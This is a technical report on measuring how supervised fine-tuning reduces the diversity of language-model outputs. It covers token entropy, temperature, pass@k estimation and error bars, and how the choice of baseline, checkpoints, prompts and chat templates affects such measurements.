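# Measuring how much output diversity supervised fine-tuning costs a language model

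## What supervised fine-tuning does to the spread of a model's outputs

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is a standard stage in making chat and reasoning models. Developers first pre-train a language model on a very large body of text. In SFT, they train it further on a much smaller set of prompts paired with good answers, written by people or another model, which makes the model more likely to give answers like these. SFT usually improves individual answers, but it often also makes repeated answers to the same prompt more alike. Many papers call this diversity collapse, but this report calls it narrowing to include mild cases.

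Some narrowing is harmless, such as when a model stops making a certain mistake. But a model that used to solve a hard problem once in fifty attempts and now never solves it has lost something useful, even if its average score has gone up. Both changes can lower a variety score by the same amount, which is much of why narrowing is hard to measure.

### A model as a distribution over answers

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. To sample an answer, a program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats until it draws an end marker. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the model defines a probability distribution over all possible answers to a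 prompt, and each run draws one answer from that distribution.

A single model's distribution can include both right and wrong answers to the same problem, each with its own probability. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school maths word problems. In one problem, Jeff and Brad divide 100 dollars, with Jeff getting four times as much as Brad, and the solver must find Jeff's share. The human solution splits the money into five shares of 20 dollars and gives Jeff four of them. One of the models trained for the paper instead solved the equation x + 4x = 100. Other samples gave wrong answers of 400 or 100 dollars.

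Token entropy measures how spread out the probabilities for the next token are. It is −Σ p ln p over the vocabulary, measured in nats. It is zero when one token has all the probability, and ln 4, or about 1.39 nats, when four tokens share it equally.

Temperature changes the spread of outputs during sampling without changing the model. At temperature T, the sampling program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so they sum to one. For example, if four tokens have probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, they become 0.53, 0.30, 0.13 and 0.03 at T = 0.5, and 0.33, 0.28, 0.23 and 0.16 at T = 2. At T = 0, by convention, the program always takes the most probable token.

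### What training on one answer does to the others

SFT adjusts the model's weights to lower the cross-entropy loss. For one example, this loss is −ln p(answer | prompt), where p is the probability that the model gives to the example answer. *Finetuning with Sampling* (2026) gives the SFT objective in this form, averaged over a dataset of expert answers. The probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, so the logarithm turns the loss into a sum with one term for each token. At each position, only the token in the example counts as right, even if other tokens would have been sensible.

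Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, worked out how a training step affects the tokens that compete with the one in the training example. A model computes a raw score, or logit, for each token. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the results. If the example's token has probability p, a step raises its logit in proportion to 1 − p and lowers every other token's logit in proportion to that token's own probability. In their example, four tokens have probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and the training answer contains the third, so the logits change by −0.4, −0.3, +0.8 and −0.1.

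Suppose now that these are four ways to begin a correct solution of the dollar problem, and that the one solution in the training set begins with "Five". Applying the rule repeatedly, with a step size of 1, gives these values:

| | "Brad" | "Let" | "Five" | "The" | Token entropy (nats) | Chance that two samples match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.28 | 0.30 |
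| After 1 step | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.43 | 0.09 | 1.26 | 0.31 |
| After 5 steps | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.84 | 0.03 | 0.61 | 0.71 |

The first step hardly changes the spread, because "Five" was one of the less likely openings and its probability had room to rise. By the fifth step, "Five" has 84% of the probability, and the three other openings, all valid, share the rest. Nothing in the rule stops the process, since the loss reaches zero only when "Five" has probability 1. Li and colleagues make the same point with the sentence "I like coffee". Training on it lowers the probability of "tea", which is also a good ending.

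Small changes in token probabilities compound over a long answer. If each of the 100 tokens in an answer has probability 0.99, the model produces exactly that answer in 37% of samples. If each has probability 0.999, it does so in 90%.

The table treats one prompt in isolation. In a real network, all prompts share the same weights, so what the model learns on the training prompts carries over to new ones. This is why narrowing shows up on test problems. Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, compare this narrowing to overconfidence in classifiers. When a straight boundary can separate a linear classifier's training data, continued training provably drives its predicted probabilities to 0 or 1. They suggest by analogy, without a proof, that something similar probably happens in large reasoning models.

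Training with cross-entropy does not inherently narrow a model's outputs. If the training set contained the dollar problem many times, with the four openings equally often, the loss would be lowest when the model gave each opening a probability of 0.25, and the token entropy would rise to 1.39 nats. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) finds that SFT on limited data can leave a model's outputs either less or more varied than its training data, and that the gap shrinks as the data grow.

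More data will not help much if the data are narrow. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, examined Olmo 3, a family of models whose makers released the intermediate versions. One version went through SFT on about 2.3 million worked answers, all from two teacher models. It lost an average of 62% of the pre-trained model's semantic diversity (variety in what the outputs mean) across 15 tasks. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this loss to the small number of teachers, which is plausible, but they compared finished models and did not vary the number of teachers.

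### The first observation, in 2021

Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI came across the effect while training a verifier, a second model that scores candidate solutions. The first model would produce 100 solutions to a problem and the verifier would pick one, so they needed the 100 to include a correct solution as often as possible.

"Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems" fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 model on the GSM8K training set of about 7,500 problems for 100 epochs, or passes through the data. Throughout training, it tested the model on other GSM8K problems, allowing either one guess per problem or 100. With 100 guesses, a problem counted as solved if at least one guess was right. These measures are now called pass@1 and pass@k (here with k = 100), and pass@k is also called coverage.

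The single-guess score kept rising almost throughout training, even though the model soon began to overfit, as measured by test loss. The 100-guess score peaked within the first few epochs and then fell. Cobbe and colleagues attributed the fall to overconfidence, because a model that sees the same answers repeatedly puts too much probability on its preferred solutions, which does no visible harm until someone draws many samples. They therefore trained their generators for only 2 epochs. With this limit, the 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier, trained on the full training set, slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model that gave one answer.

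The experiment has two weaknesses as evidence about variety. Cobbe and colleagues generated the single guesses at temperature 0 and the 100 guesses at 0.7, so the two curves differ in more than the number of guesses. They also measured only how many problems were solved, and inferred from this that the solutions had become more alike. Dang and colleagues later addressed both weaknesses using two much smaller models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-0.5B. They computed all their scores from the same 100 samples per problem and again found that pass@1 rose while pass@4 and pass@32 peaked early. For Gemma-2-2B, they also measured the variety of the solutions directly and found that it fell as SFT went on.

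### Four things that can narrow

"Variety" can refer to at least four properties of a model's outputs, and the dollar problem serves to tell them apart.

- The set of problems solved within k tries. This is a property of a whole test set. It narrows when the dollar problem, which the model used to solve at least once in k samples, drops out of reach.
- The final answers to one problem. Samples that end in 80, 400 and 100 are varied in this sense. Since 80 is the only right answer, a model that becomes perfect at this problem must lose all of this variety.
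- The solution methods. Splitting the money into five shares and solving x + 4x = 100 are different methods with the same final answer.
- The wording. "Brad gets a fifth of the money" and "one share out of five goes to Brad" state the same step of the same method.

During supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the variety of a model's answers and the variety of its methods often fall together. Dang and colleagues sampled 100 solutions to each GSM8K test problem and computed the fraction of distinct final answers and the fraction of distinct sequences of arithmetic operations, a proxy for method. They also compared the solutions' embeddings, lists of numbers that a separate model assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. Longer SFT reduced variety on all three measures, as the samples converged on a single line of reasoning and a single answer.

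In other cases, semantic diversity falls sharply with little change in coverage. Karouzos and colleagues found that the Olmo 3 version fine-tuned on outputs from two teacher models kept only 36% of the pre-trained model's semantic diversity on GSM8K. Every model in their comparison, including the pre-trained one, solved 94–97% of the problems within 16 tries. But GSM8K is easy for these models, so there was little room for a difference in coverage to appear.

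A harder test gave a similar but less clear result. Dang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on OpenThoughts-114k, a collection of maths, science and coding questions with answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and tested it on problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. The solutions became less varied during training, but pass@k did not fall. Its growth slowed at k = 16 and k = 32, while pass@1 kept rising steadily. A falling variety score is therefore weak evidence that coverage has dropped.

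Diversity of wording can rise while diversity of meaning falls. On WritingPrompts, a set of prompts for short fiction, Karouzos and colleagues found that lexical diversity, the variety of words and word sequences, rose from 0.23 in the pre-trained Olmo 3 to 0.80 in the finished reasoning model. Semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. These changes reflect all the training after pre-training, including preference tuning and reinforcement learning, so it is unknown how much SFT contributed.

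### Uses that need spread

One use is best-of-N, in which a system samples N answers and keeps the one that a selector scores highest. The selector may be a verifier like that of Cobbe and colleagues, a suite of tests for a program, or a majority vote over final answers. No selector can pick a right answer that is not among the N, so coverage limits how well this method can do. Variety in wording raises that limit only if it also produces new answers.

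Later reinforcement learning also depends on the spread that SFT leaves. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model trains on answers it has sampled itself. An automatic check scores each answer, for instance by comparing the final number with the known solution, and training raises the probability of the answers that pass. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is an RLVR algorithm that samples a group of answers to each problem and compares each answer's score with the group average. Suppose two of eight answers to the dollar problem end in 80 and score 1, while the other six score 0. The average is 0.25, so the two right answers are 0.75 above it and become more likely, while the six wrong ones are 0.25 below it and become less likely. If all eight scored the same, the model would learn nothing from the comparison. RLVR usually starts from a model that has been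 through SFT, so if SFT has made a method extremely rare, the model will seldom sample it and RLVR will seldom be able to reinforce it.

Open-ended writing has no correct answer to check against, and people may want variety for its own sake. Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared six models before and after SFT on Alpaca, a public set of instructions with example responses. They used Self-BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 that rises as a model's responses to one prompt share more words and phrases. On story continuation, Mistral-12B's score rose from 11.4 to 22.5, and the scores of four of the other five models also rose. Mistral-12B's stories also improved in quality, from 3.9 to 4.8 out of 5, as rated by a language model. Qwen-3-8B's Self-BLEU score fell slightly, from 24.9 to 22.3. Its developers had already trained it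 beyond pre-training, and before the new SFT it kept attempting step-by-step reasoning when the prompt called for a story.

The wording became less varied in these experiments but more varied in Olmo 3. The two studies differ in their models, training data, stages of training and measures of diversity. Self-BLEU compares responses with one another, while Karouzos and colleagues counted distinct word sequences. That count also falls when a single response repeats itself, so a model can score higher just by no longer repeating itself within a response, even if its stories remain as similar to one another as before.

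## Choosing the baseline, the checkpoints and the sampling settings

Testers measure the loss of diversity by comparing the fine-tuned model's outputs with a reference set, so the result depends on the reference, on which saved versions of the model they test, and on the prompts and sampling settings they use for all the outputs. Any of these choices can create an apparent loss that fine-tuning did not cause, or hide a real one.

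### The reference model

Most studies use the pre-trained model as the baseline. This measures the combined effect of everything done since pre-training, which is useful for deciding whether to fine-tune at all. A fair comparison is hard because pre-trained models often ignore the requested answer format, and some of their variety comes only from failing to follow instructions.

Someone deciding how long to train needs an early fine-tuned checkpoint as the baseline instead, saved after perhaps half a pass through the data. That checkpoint has already learned much of the format, so later changes in diversity mostly reflect the extra training.

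The reference can also be the population that the training answers came from, such as all the programmers who solved a given problem. This comparison can show whether the model's output has too much variety or too little.

The choice of baseline can reverse a result. One Olmo 3 version went through SFT twice, first on answers from two teacher models and then on answers from a broader set of sources. On GSM8K, Karouzos and colleagues measured a semantic diversity of 0.172 for the pre-trained model, 0.061 after the first round and 0.105 after the second. Diversity after the second round was therefore 72% higher than after the first, but 39% lower than in the pre-trained model.

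A similar ambiguity affects some evidence against diversity collapse. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, compared S1.1-7B, a model fine-tuned on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1, with the instruction-tuned Qwen model it started from. On AIME 2024, pass@1 rose by 5.7 points and pass@10 by 13.5. They conclude from this result and those of three models trained with reinforcement learning that there is no consistent collapse. But a comparison with the starting model cannot show whether an earlier checkpoint of S1.1-7B had an even higher pass@10.

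### Comparing a model with the population behind its data

Skobelev and colleagues measure variety by collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match. It equals the sum of the squared probabilities of the possible answers. The collision ratio is the model's collision probability divided by the population's. At a ratio of 1, the model's answers match each other as often as the population's do. At 2, the model has half as many effective choices as the population, and below 1 it is more varied.

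If people solving the dollar problem use its four openings equally often, two people will choose the same opening 25% of the time. After five training steps on a single solution, two answers from the model in the earlier example share an opening 71% of the time, so the ratio is nearly 3. Long answers such as programs almost never match exactly, so Skobelev and colleagues instead measure the average similarity between two such answers, on a scale from 0 to 1.

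Their main theorem links this measure to the loss that SFT minimises:

|C(model) − C(population)| ≤ √KL

C is the collision probability or the average similarity. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the population to the model, is the model's excess loss, the amount by which its average cross-entropy on fresh answers from the population exceeds the lowest possible value. C is an average over pairs of answers, so it can differ greatly between model and population only if their distributions over pairs are far apart. Pinsker's inequality limits that distance to the square root of half the divergence between the two distributions over pairs. A pair of independent answers has twice the divergence of a single answer, so the distance is at most the square root of KL.

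Near-optimal loss limits how far a model's diversity can be from the population's. For example, if two samples from the population match 25% of the time, two samples from a model with an excess loss of 0.01 nats must match between 15% and 35% of the time.

The guarantee applies to loss on new answers, so it does not cover a model that has memorised its training set, as the overfitted GSM8K models of Cobbe and colleagues had begun to do. It also weakens as answers get longer, because excess loss adds up over tokens. The bound rules nothing out once the total reaches 1 nat, which is an average of 0.002 nats per token for a 500-token program. Skobelev and colleagues acknowledge that it is not informative for their own results on programs.

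The theorem limits the size of the error but not its direction. Averaged over many training runs, the gap in collision probability is the sum of three terms. The first two, the variance between runs and the squared bias of the average run, always increase repetition. The third depends on how the average run's errors line up with the population's preferences. It is negative when the model gives too little probability to the most common answers, and can then outweigh the other two. Skobelev and colleagues trained 20,000 small models on two artificial languages with known probabilities and found gaps in both directions.

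They then turned to human data, using four instruction-tuned models of 2 to 4 billion parameters, two from Google's Gemma family and two from Alibaba's Qwen3.5. The first task was to answer questions from three opinion surveys as a member of a given demographic group. Before fine-tuning, three of the models had median collision ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. Qwen3.5-2B started close to 1, but small training sets raised its ratio to as much as 2.2 on the General Social Survey. Beyond roughly 3,000 examples, all four models stayed within 10% of 1 on all three surveys. The largest training sets also gave median ratios of 1.03 to 1.08 against respondents whose answers were not used in training or validation.

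The second task used CodeNet, a collection of human solutions to programming problems, and compared the structure of the programs. The ratios moved towards 1 from both sides:

| Model family | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning on all the data |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 1.64 | 0.97 |
| Gemma | 1.04 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.74 | 0.92 |

A drop in diversity from the base model is not always a loss. In the Qwen rows, the models' programs were more varied than those of human programmers before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning made the programs more alike, which brought their diversity closer to the human level.

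Whether matching the population is a good goal depends on the population. A model that perfectly copied the spread of two teachers would have a ratio of 1, even though it would have lost every method that neither teacher uses. Best-of-N might benefit from more variety than people show. The measure also ignores correctness. The human programs were all accepted solutions, while the model's score covered every program that Python could parse, including incorrect ones.

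Skobelev and colleagues held out respondents and submissions, but they also tested the models on survey questions and programming problems that appeared in training. Their results show that SFT can teach the right spread of outputs for familiar prompts, but not whether that spread carries over to new ones.

### A ladder of checkpoints

Changing the amount of data is a different experiment from changing the length of training. In the survey study, every run made three passes through its data in batches of 16. The smallest run, with 8 examples, took 3 update steps, and the largest, with 4.7 million, took about 880,000. The improvement could therefore come from more examples, more steps or both.

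To measure how much diversity a model loses with longer training, a tester needs a checkpoint ladder, a series of saved models from one run that differ only in how long they trained. The training data, learning rate, batch size and any adapter stay fixed. An adapter is a small set of added weights that fine-tuning adjusts while the original weights stay frozen. Skobelev and colleagues used LoRA, a common type of adapter, and trained less than 1% of the parameters. Changing the adapter's size would confound a comparison of training durations because it also changes how much fine-tuning can alter the model.

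Saving checkpoints at doubling intervals works well, for instance after a quarter, a half, 1, 2, 4 and 8 epochs. This puts more of them early in training, where Cobbe and colleagues saw the 100-guess score peak. Each checkpoint also needs a held-out loss, the average prediction error on example answers kept out of training. The loss shows whether variety fell while the model was still learning the population of answers or after it had begun to overfit.

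Many recipes, including that of Skobelev and colleagues, lower the learning rate towards zero over the run. A checkpoint halfway through an eight-epoch run is therefore saved while the rate is still high, whereas a four-epoch run ends at a very low rate, so the two models can differ after the same number of steps. A constant rate after a short warm-up avoids this problem. Separate full runs for each duration are closer to normal practice, but they change the schedule as well as the duration.

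With a single ladder, the tester also cannot tell an effect of training from chance variation between runs. The tester should repeat the ladder with different random seeds for the order of the examples and the adapter's initial weights. Skobelev and colleagues trained 100 models at every data size for the artificial languages but used only one seed for the surveys and programs, so their curves on human data do not show how much results vary between runs.

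A second ladder of checkpoints, trained for the same number of steps but on new examples instead of repeated ones, would directly test whether repetition causes most of the loss. That could explain why coverage fell when Cobbe and colleagues kept repeating the same problems, while diversity approached the right level when Skobelev and colleagues added new answers.

### Temperature and truncation

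The choice of temperature can produce what looks like narrowing or hide narrowing that has occurred. The table shows how large this effect is for the four openings of the dollar problem, giving the chance that two samples open the same way before training and after five training steps on one solution.

| Temperature | Before training | After 5 steps | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.97 | 0.58 |
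| 1 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.05 |

Even when both models are sampled at the same temperature, the measured gap ranges from 0.58 to 0.05 depending on the temperature. It can disappear if the temperatures differ, since the original model at 0.5 and the trained model at 2 both score 0.39. The example makes high temperatures look better than they are, because all four openings are sensible. A real vocabulary contains many thousands of tokens that make no sense at a given point, and high temperatures also raise their probability.

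Comparing models at the same temperature shows how training changed the model's distribution, while comparing each at its own best temperature shows what a user would lose in practice. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested nine reasoning models on three maths benchmarks at temperatures from 0 to 1. Changing the temperature moved a model's pass@1 by up to 15 points, so one shared setting can put a model at a serious disadvantage. They recommend tuning the temperature for each model. Their sweep covers only pass@1, and the best temperature for pass@k may well be higher, since pass@k benefits from varied samples.

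The choice of sampling settings made little difference in the Olmo 3 study, which used a matched temperature of 0.6. Karouzos and colleagues found that these settings lowered the pre-trained model's semantic diversity by 11% on average compared with its recommended settings, far less than the 62% loss after SFT on two teachers.

Truncating the token distribution during sampling can exaggerate how much fine-tuning narrows a model's output. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, while top-k keeps the k most probable tokens. With top-p at 0.8, the original model in the example can still produce three of the four openings. The trained model gives "Five" a probability of 0.84, so it can produce only "Five", and truncation turns a large loss of variety into a total one. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that changing top-p alone moved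 pass@1 by up to 8 points.

The best safeguard is a temperature sweep. The tester samples from every checkpoint and the reference at several temperatures, such as 0.2 to 1.4 in steps of 0.2, with truncation switched off. The tester then plots accuracy and variety at each temperature. If a gap appears at matched temperatures but vanishes when each model uses its own best temperature, SFT has mostly sharpened the distribution, and a user can undo the effect by changing the temperature. If the gap remains across the range, changing the temperature will not recover what the model lost. The tester should choose the best temperatures on separate problems, because picking the highest of several noisy scores on the test set inflates the result.

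Scores on small tests can be very noisy. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so one extra correct answer adds 3.3 points to pass@1. Hochlehnert and colleagues found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across evaluation runs that differed only in the random seed, and they recommend at least ten runs on tests this small. That recommendation does not cover how many samples pass@k needs for each problem.

### Prompts and chat templates

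A pre-trained model may be able to solve a problem but still fail the test because it continues the question instead of answering it, or never states a final answer in the expected form. Olmo 3's pre-trained version scored 1.6% at pass@1 on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, but 23.9% on MBPP, a similar set. The low HumanEval score may reflect format more than ability, although Karouzos and colleagues did not test this. Format failures lower the reference model's coverage and can make SFT seem to have taught new skills when it mainly taught the format.

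The usual remedy is a few-shot prompt, which shows the model several solved examples before the real problem, but the examples can introduce their own bias. If they all use equations, the pre-trained model will tend to use equations too, which reduces its diversity before the comparison begins. Rotating several sets of examples reduces this risk. Reporting how many answers the scoring program could not parse also helps.

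Fine-tuned models normally receive their prompts inside a chat template, a fixed wrapper of special markers that separates the user's text from the model's reply. *The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues, 2025) compared the outputs of five instruction-tuned models with and without the template on nine open-ended tasks, keeping each model's instructions and weights the same. Outputs were more varied without the template in 41 of the 45 comparisons. On one story-completion task, removing it raised the semantic diversity of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's outputs from 0.19 to 0.38.

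A tester who gives the pre-trained model a bare prompt and the fine-tuned model its template will measure the combined effect of the training and the template. The template also interferes with temperature sweeps. Yun and colleagues found that raising the temperature increased variety much less when the template was present.

Dropping the template does not make the comparison neutral, because it can also make the fine-tuned model less accurate. Yun and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B with a template, and it then solved 39% of GSM8K problems with the template but only 24% without it, slightly below the pre-trained model's 26%. Some of the variety that returns without the template may therefore be errors. When they fine-tuned the same model without any template, it solved 44%, and its outputs were more varied than the template-trained model's on eight of the nine tasks.

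The practical choice is to run each fine-tuned checkpoint both with and without the template. The result with the template shows how much diversity most users will get, and the difference between the two results shows how much of the loss of diversity depends on the prompt. The training format must stay the same across checkpoints.

Default settings can undermine the comparison unnoticed. In the CodeNet experiment, Skobelev and colleagues used each model's defaults for some settings. Qwen3.5-4B's template turned on step-by-step reasoning before the answer, while Qwen3.5-2B's did not. For one of the four models, only 13.5% of outputs were valid Python before fine-tuning, and 89.7% were afterwards. Its diversity score before fine-tuning is therefore based on a small and probably unrepresentative share of its outputs.

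### Overlap between training and test problems

If the fine-tuning data include a test problem and one solution to it, the model may learn to repeat that solution, which raises its success probability on the problem but reduces the variety of its methods. Such problems make SFT seem to reduce diversity more than it would on new problems when the measure is variety, and less when the measure is pass@k, because the memorised problems count as solved.

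Karouzos and colleagues searched the Olmo 3 post-training data for runs of 13 words or symbols that also occur in the test problems. Nine of their 15 test sets had an overlap of at most 2%, while the other six, including HumanEval and two sets of MATH problems, had between 7% and 30%. The patterns of diversity loss were the same in both groups, which is somewhat reassuring. However, the search misses paraphrased problems, so a low overlap does not prove that the training data contained none of the test problems.

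Test problems published after the training data were collected protect better against overlap with that data. Hochlehnert and colleagues compared results on the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions for this reason, and found that several gains that reinforcement learning produced on the 2024 problems did not carry over to the 2025 ones. When only older tests are available, the tester can score the overlapping and clean problems separately.

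### What a report must state

A reader needs the following details to judge a claim about narrowing:

- The exact reference, and whether it had already gone through instruction tuning. If the reference is a population, the report should explain how the sample was drawn.
- The number of training examples, how many people or models wrote the answers, and how many different answers each prompt has.
- The learning rate and its schedule, the batch size, the adapter settings, and the number of training seeds, with the number of steps and the held-out loss for each checkpoint.
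- The full prompt, including any template, system message and few-shot examples, and whether step-by-step reasoning was on.
- The temperature, top-p, top-k and maximum answer length for each model, including any values left at their defaults.
- The results of the temperature sweep, and which problems served to choose the best temperatures.
- The number of samples per problem, the number of evaluation runs and the spread between them.
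- The share of answers that hit the length limit or that the scoring program could not read, and how the scores treat them. SFT on long reasoning traces tends to lengthen answers, so a limit that suits the reference model may cut off the fine-tuned one.
- The overlap between the test problems and the fine-tuning data, and the method used to find it.
- The software version and hardware. Hochlehnert and colleagues saw the same model's AIME 2024 score differ by up to 8 points between computing clusters.
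- The sampled outputs themselves, so that others can apply a different measure of variety without repeating the experiment.

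## Estimating pass@k from a limited number of samples

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

For a test set, pass@k is the mean of the individual problems' pass@k values. Suppose a test has two problems, with success probabilities of 0.5 and 0.01. Pass@10 is 0.999 for the first and 0.096 for the second, so the test's pass@10 is 0.55. Averaging the two probabilities first and then applying the formula gives 0.95, because this treats both problems as having a success probability of 0.255.

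A tester cannot observe p directly, only the number of correct answers, c, among n sampled answers to each problem. Singh and Singh (2026) point out in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* that p also depends on the evaluation set-up, including the length limit, answer parser and scorer.

### The unbiased estimator

Chen, Tworek and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the standard estimator in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). The tester samples n answers, with n at least k, and considers every way of picking k of them. There are C(n, k) ways to pick k answers from n, and C(n − c, k) of these contain only wrong answers. The share of picks with at least one correct answer is

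1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

If there are fewer than k wrong answers, every pick contains a correct one and the estimate is 1.

Any particular k answers are independent attempts, so they are all wrong with probability (1 − p)^k. The ratio in the formula is the fraction of all possible picks of k answers that are all wrong, so its expected value is also (1 − p)^k. The picks overlap, which affects how much the estimate varies but not its average. A program can avoid very large numbers by computing the ratio as the product of (1 − k/j) for j from n − c + 1 to n.

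Suppose one of 20 answers is correct and the tester wants pass@10. Half of all picks of 10 include the correct answer, so the estimate is 0.50. A simpler method estimates p as 1/20 and puts it into the first formula, which gives 1 − 0.95^10 = 0.40. If p really is 0.05, 0.40 is exactly right, which seems to favour the simpler method. But a model with p = 0.05 does not always get one answer in 20 right:

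| Correct answers out of 20 | Chance if p = 0.05 | Unbiased estimate of pass@10 | Formula with p = c/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.36 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| 4 or more | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Average, weighted by chance | | 0.40 | 0.34 |

The simpler method underestimates pass@k on average because (1 − p)^k is a convex function of p, meaning that its graph curves upwards. When c/n is below p, the estimated failure rate rises by more than it falls when c/n is above p by the same amount, so it is too high on average.

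This bias can distort a comparison between checkpoints. It disappears when p is 0 or 1, because c/n then always equals p. If SFT pushes success probabilities towards those extremes, the simpler method underestimates pass@k more for the reference model than for the fine-tuned one, and so understates any loss in coverage.

### How many samples to draw

When k = n, the only possible subset of k samples is the full set, so each problem scores 1 if any answer is correct and 0 otherwise. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) show that the variance of a single problem's estimate is (1 − p)^n − (1 − p)^(2n) for k = n and p(1 − p)/n for k = 1. If each sample has a 5% chance of being correct (p = 0.05), then with 20 samples the standard deviation is 0.48 for pass@20 and 0.05 for pass@1.

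Drawing more than k samples reduces the noise. For the same problem, the standard deviation of the pass@10 estimate is 0.49 with 10 samples, 0.32 with 20 and 0.22 with 40. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) estimated pass@64 from 256 answers per problem, which is four times k.

Many evaluations report pass@k up to k = n. *Guided-RLVR* (2026) does this with 128 samples per problem on the 30-problem AIME tests and 16 on 500 problems from MATH. The stated reason is that small, very hard tests need more attempts to show what a method can reach, while 16 are enough for the larger, easier set. At k = n, sampling noise adds a standard deviation of at most 2.2 points to the MATH score, because the score averages over 500 problems. On 30 problems it can reach 9 points, and drawing more samples does not lower that limit if k rises to match n.

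*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) draws 256 samples and recommends reporting the whole curve from k = 1 to 256, since pass@1 and coverage can move in opposite directions. But its summary measure is the change in pass@256, the noisiest kind of estimate from these samples. Pass@64 from the same samples would usually be less noisy, though less sensitive to very rare successes.

Estimating pass@k at large k is expensive because it takes many samples per problem. Drawing 256 samples for each of 500 problems means generating 128,000 answers per model. Testing six checkpoints and a reference model at seven temperatures would take more than six million. A tester can save money by using fewer samples per problem for the temperature sweep and drawing all 256 only at the chosen settings.

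### Error bars and paired comparisons

An error bar should reflect both the random sampling of answers and the choice of test problems, and bootstrapping over problems covers both. The tester computes one pass@k estimate per problem, then draws a new list of the same length from these estimates with replacement and takes its mean. After 10,000 repetitions of the draw and mean, the middle 95% of the means form an approximate 95% interval for how the score might vary on another set of similar problems.

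Also resampling the answers within each problem is a mistake when k is close to n. This treats c/n as the true p, so the results centre on the biased estimate from the simpler method.

If only these particular problems matter, and n is at least 2k, there is a direct formula for the sampling variance. Writing F for C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), an unbiased estimate of one problem's variance is

F² − C(n − c, 2k) / C(n, 2k)

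The expected value of F² is the variance plus (1 − p)^(2k), and the second term has an expected value of exactly (1 − p)^(2k). Adding the results for all m problems and dividing by m² gives the variance of the test score.

To compare two checkpoints, the tester should run both on the same problems, subtract one pass@k estimate from the other for each problem, and bootstrap the differences. Problems that are hard for one checkpoint are usually hard for the other, so subtracting cancels much of the variation between problems. Suppose each checkpoint's estimates have a standard deviation of 0.4 across 100 problems, with a correlation of 0.8 between checkpoints. The standard error of the mean difference is then 2.5 percentage points, compared with 5.7 if the tester ignores the pairing.

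Even a paired comparison needs enough problems. Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, tested a series of five SFT checkpoints on 40 Python problems, with 128 samples per problem. Averaged over three training seeds, pass@64 ranged only from 0.897 to 0.932. The difference equals 1.4 problems out of 40, too few to rank the checkpoints with any confidence.

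Neighbouring points on a pass@k curve share the same evidence. Once the number of samples n is fixed, every estimate for a problem depends only on c, the number of correct samples. A gap that appears at k = 16, 32 and 64 may therefore come from the same few lucky answers. The bootstrap also doesn't measure variation between training runs.

### Predicting pass@k beyond the samples

The unbiased estimator does not work for k greater than n, so any such figure depends on a model of how success probabilities vary between problems. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues had found in *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) that average coverage often follows a power law:

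−ln(pass@k) ≈ a × k^(−b)

When coverage is high, the left side is close to the failure rate. The pattern is a power law even though the failure rate on any single problem falls exponentially with k, which is much faster.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, attribute the difference to the hardest problems. After k attempts, most remaining failures come from problems with success probabilities below roughly 1/k, so the average failure rate depends on how many such problems there are. If success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average failure rate is 1/(k + 1), or 9% after 10 attempts and 1% after 100. A single problem with success probability p = 0.5 has a failure rate of 0.1% after 10 attempts. They prove that, under mild conditions, the average failure rate follows a power law with exponent b exactly when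 the density of success probabilities near zero is proportional to p^(b − 1).

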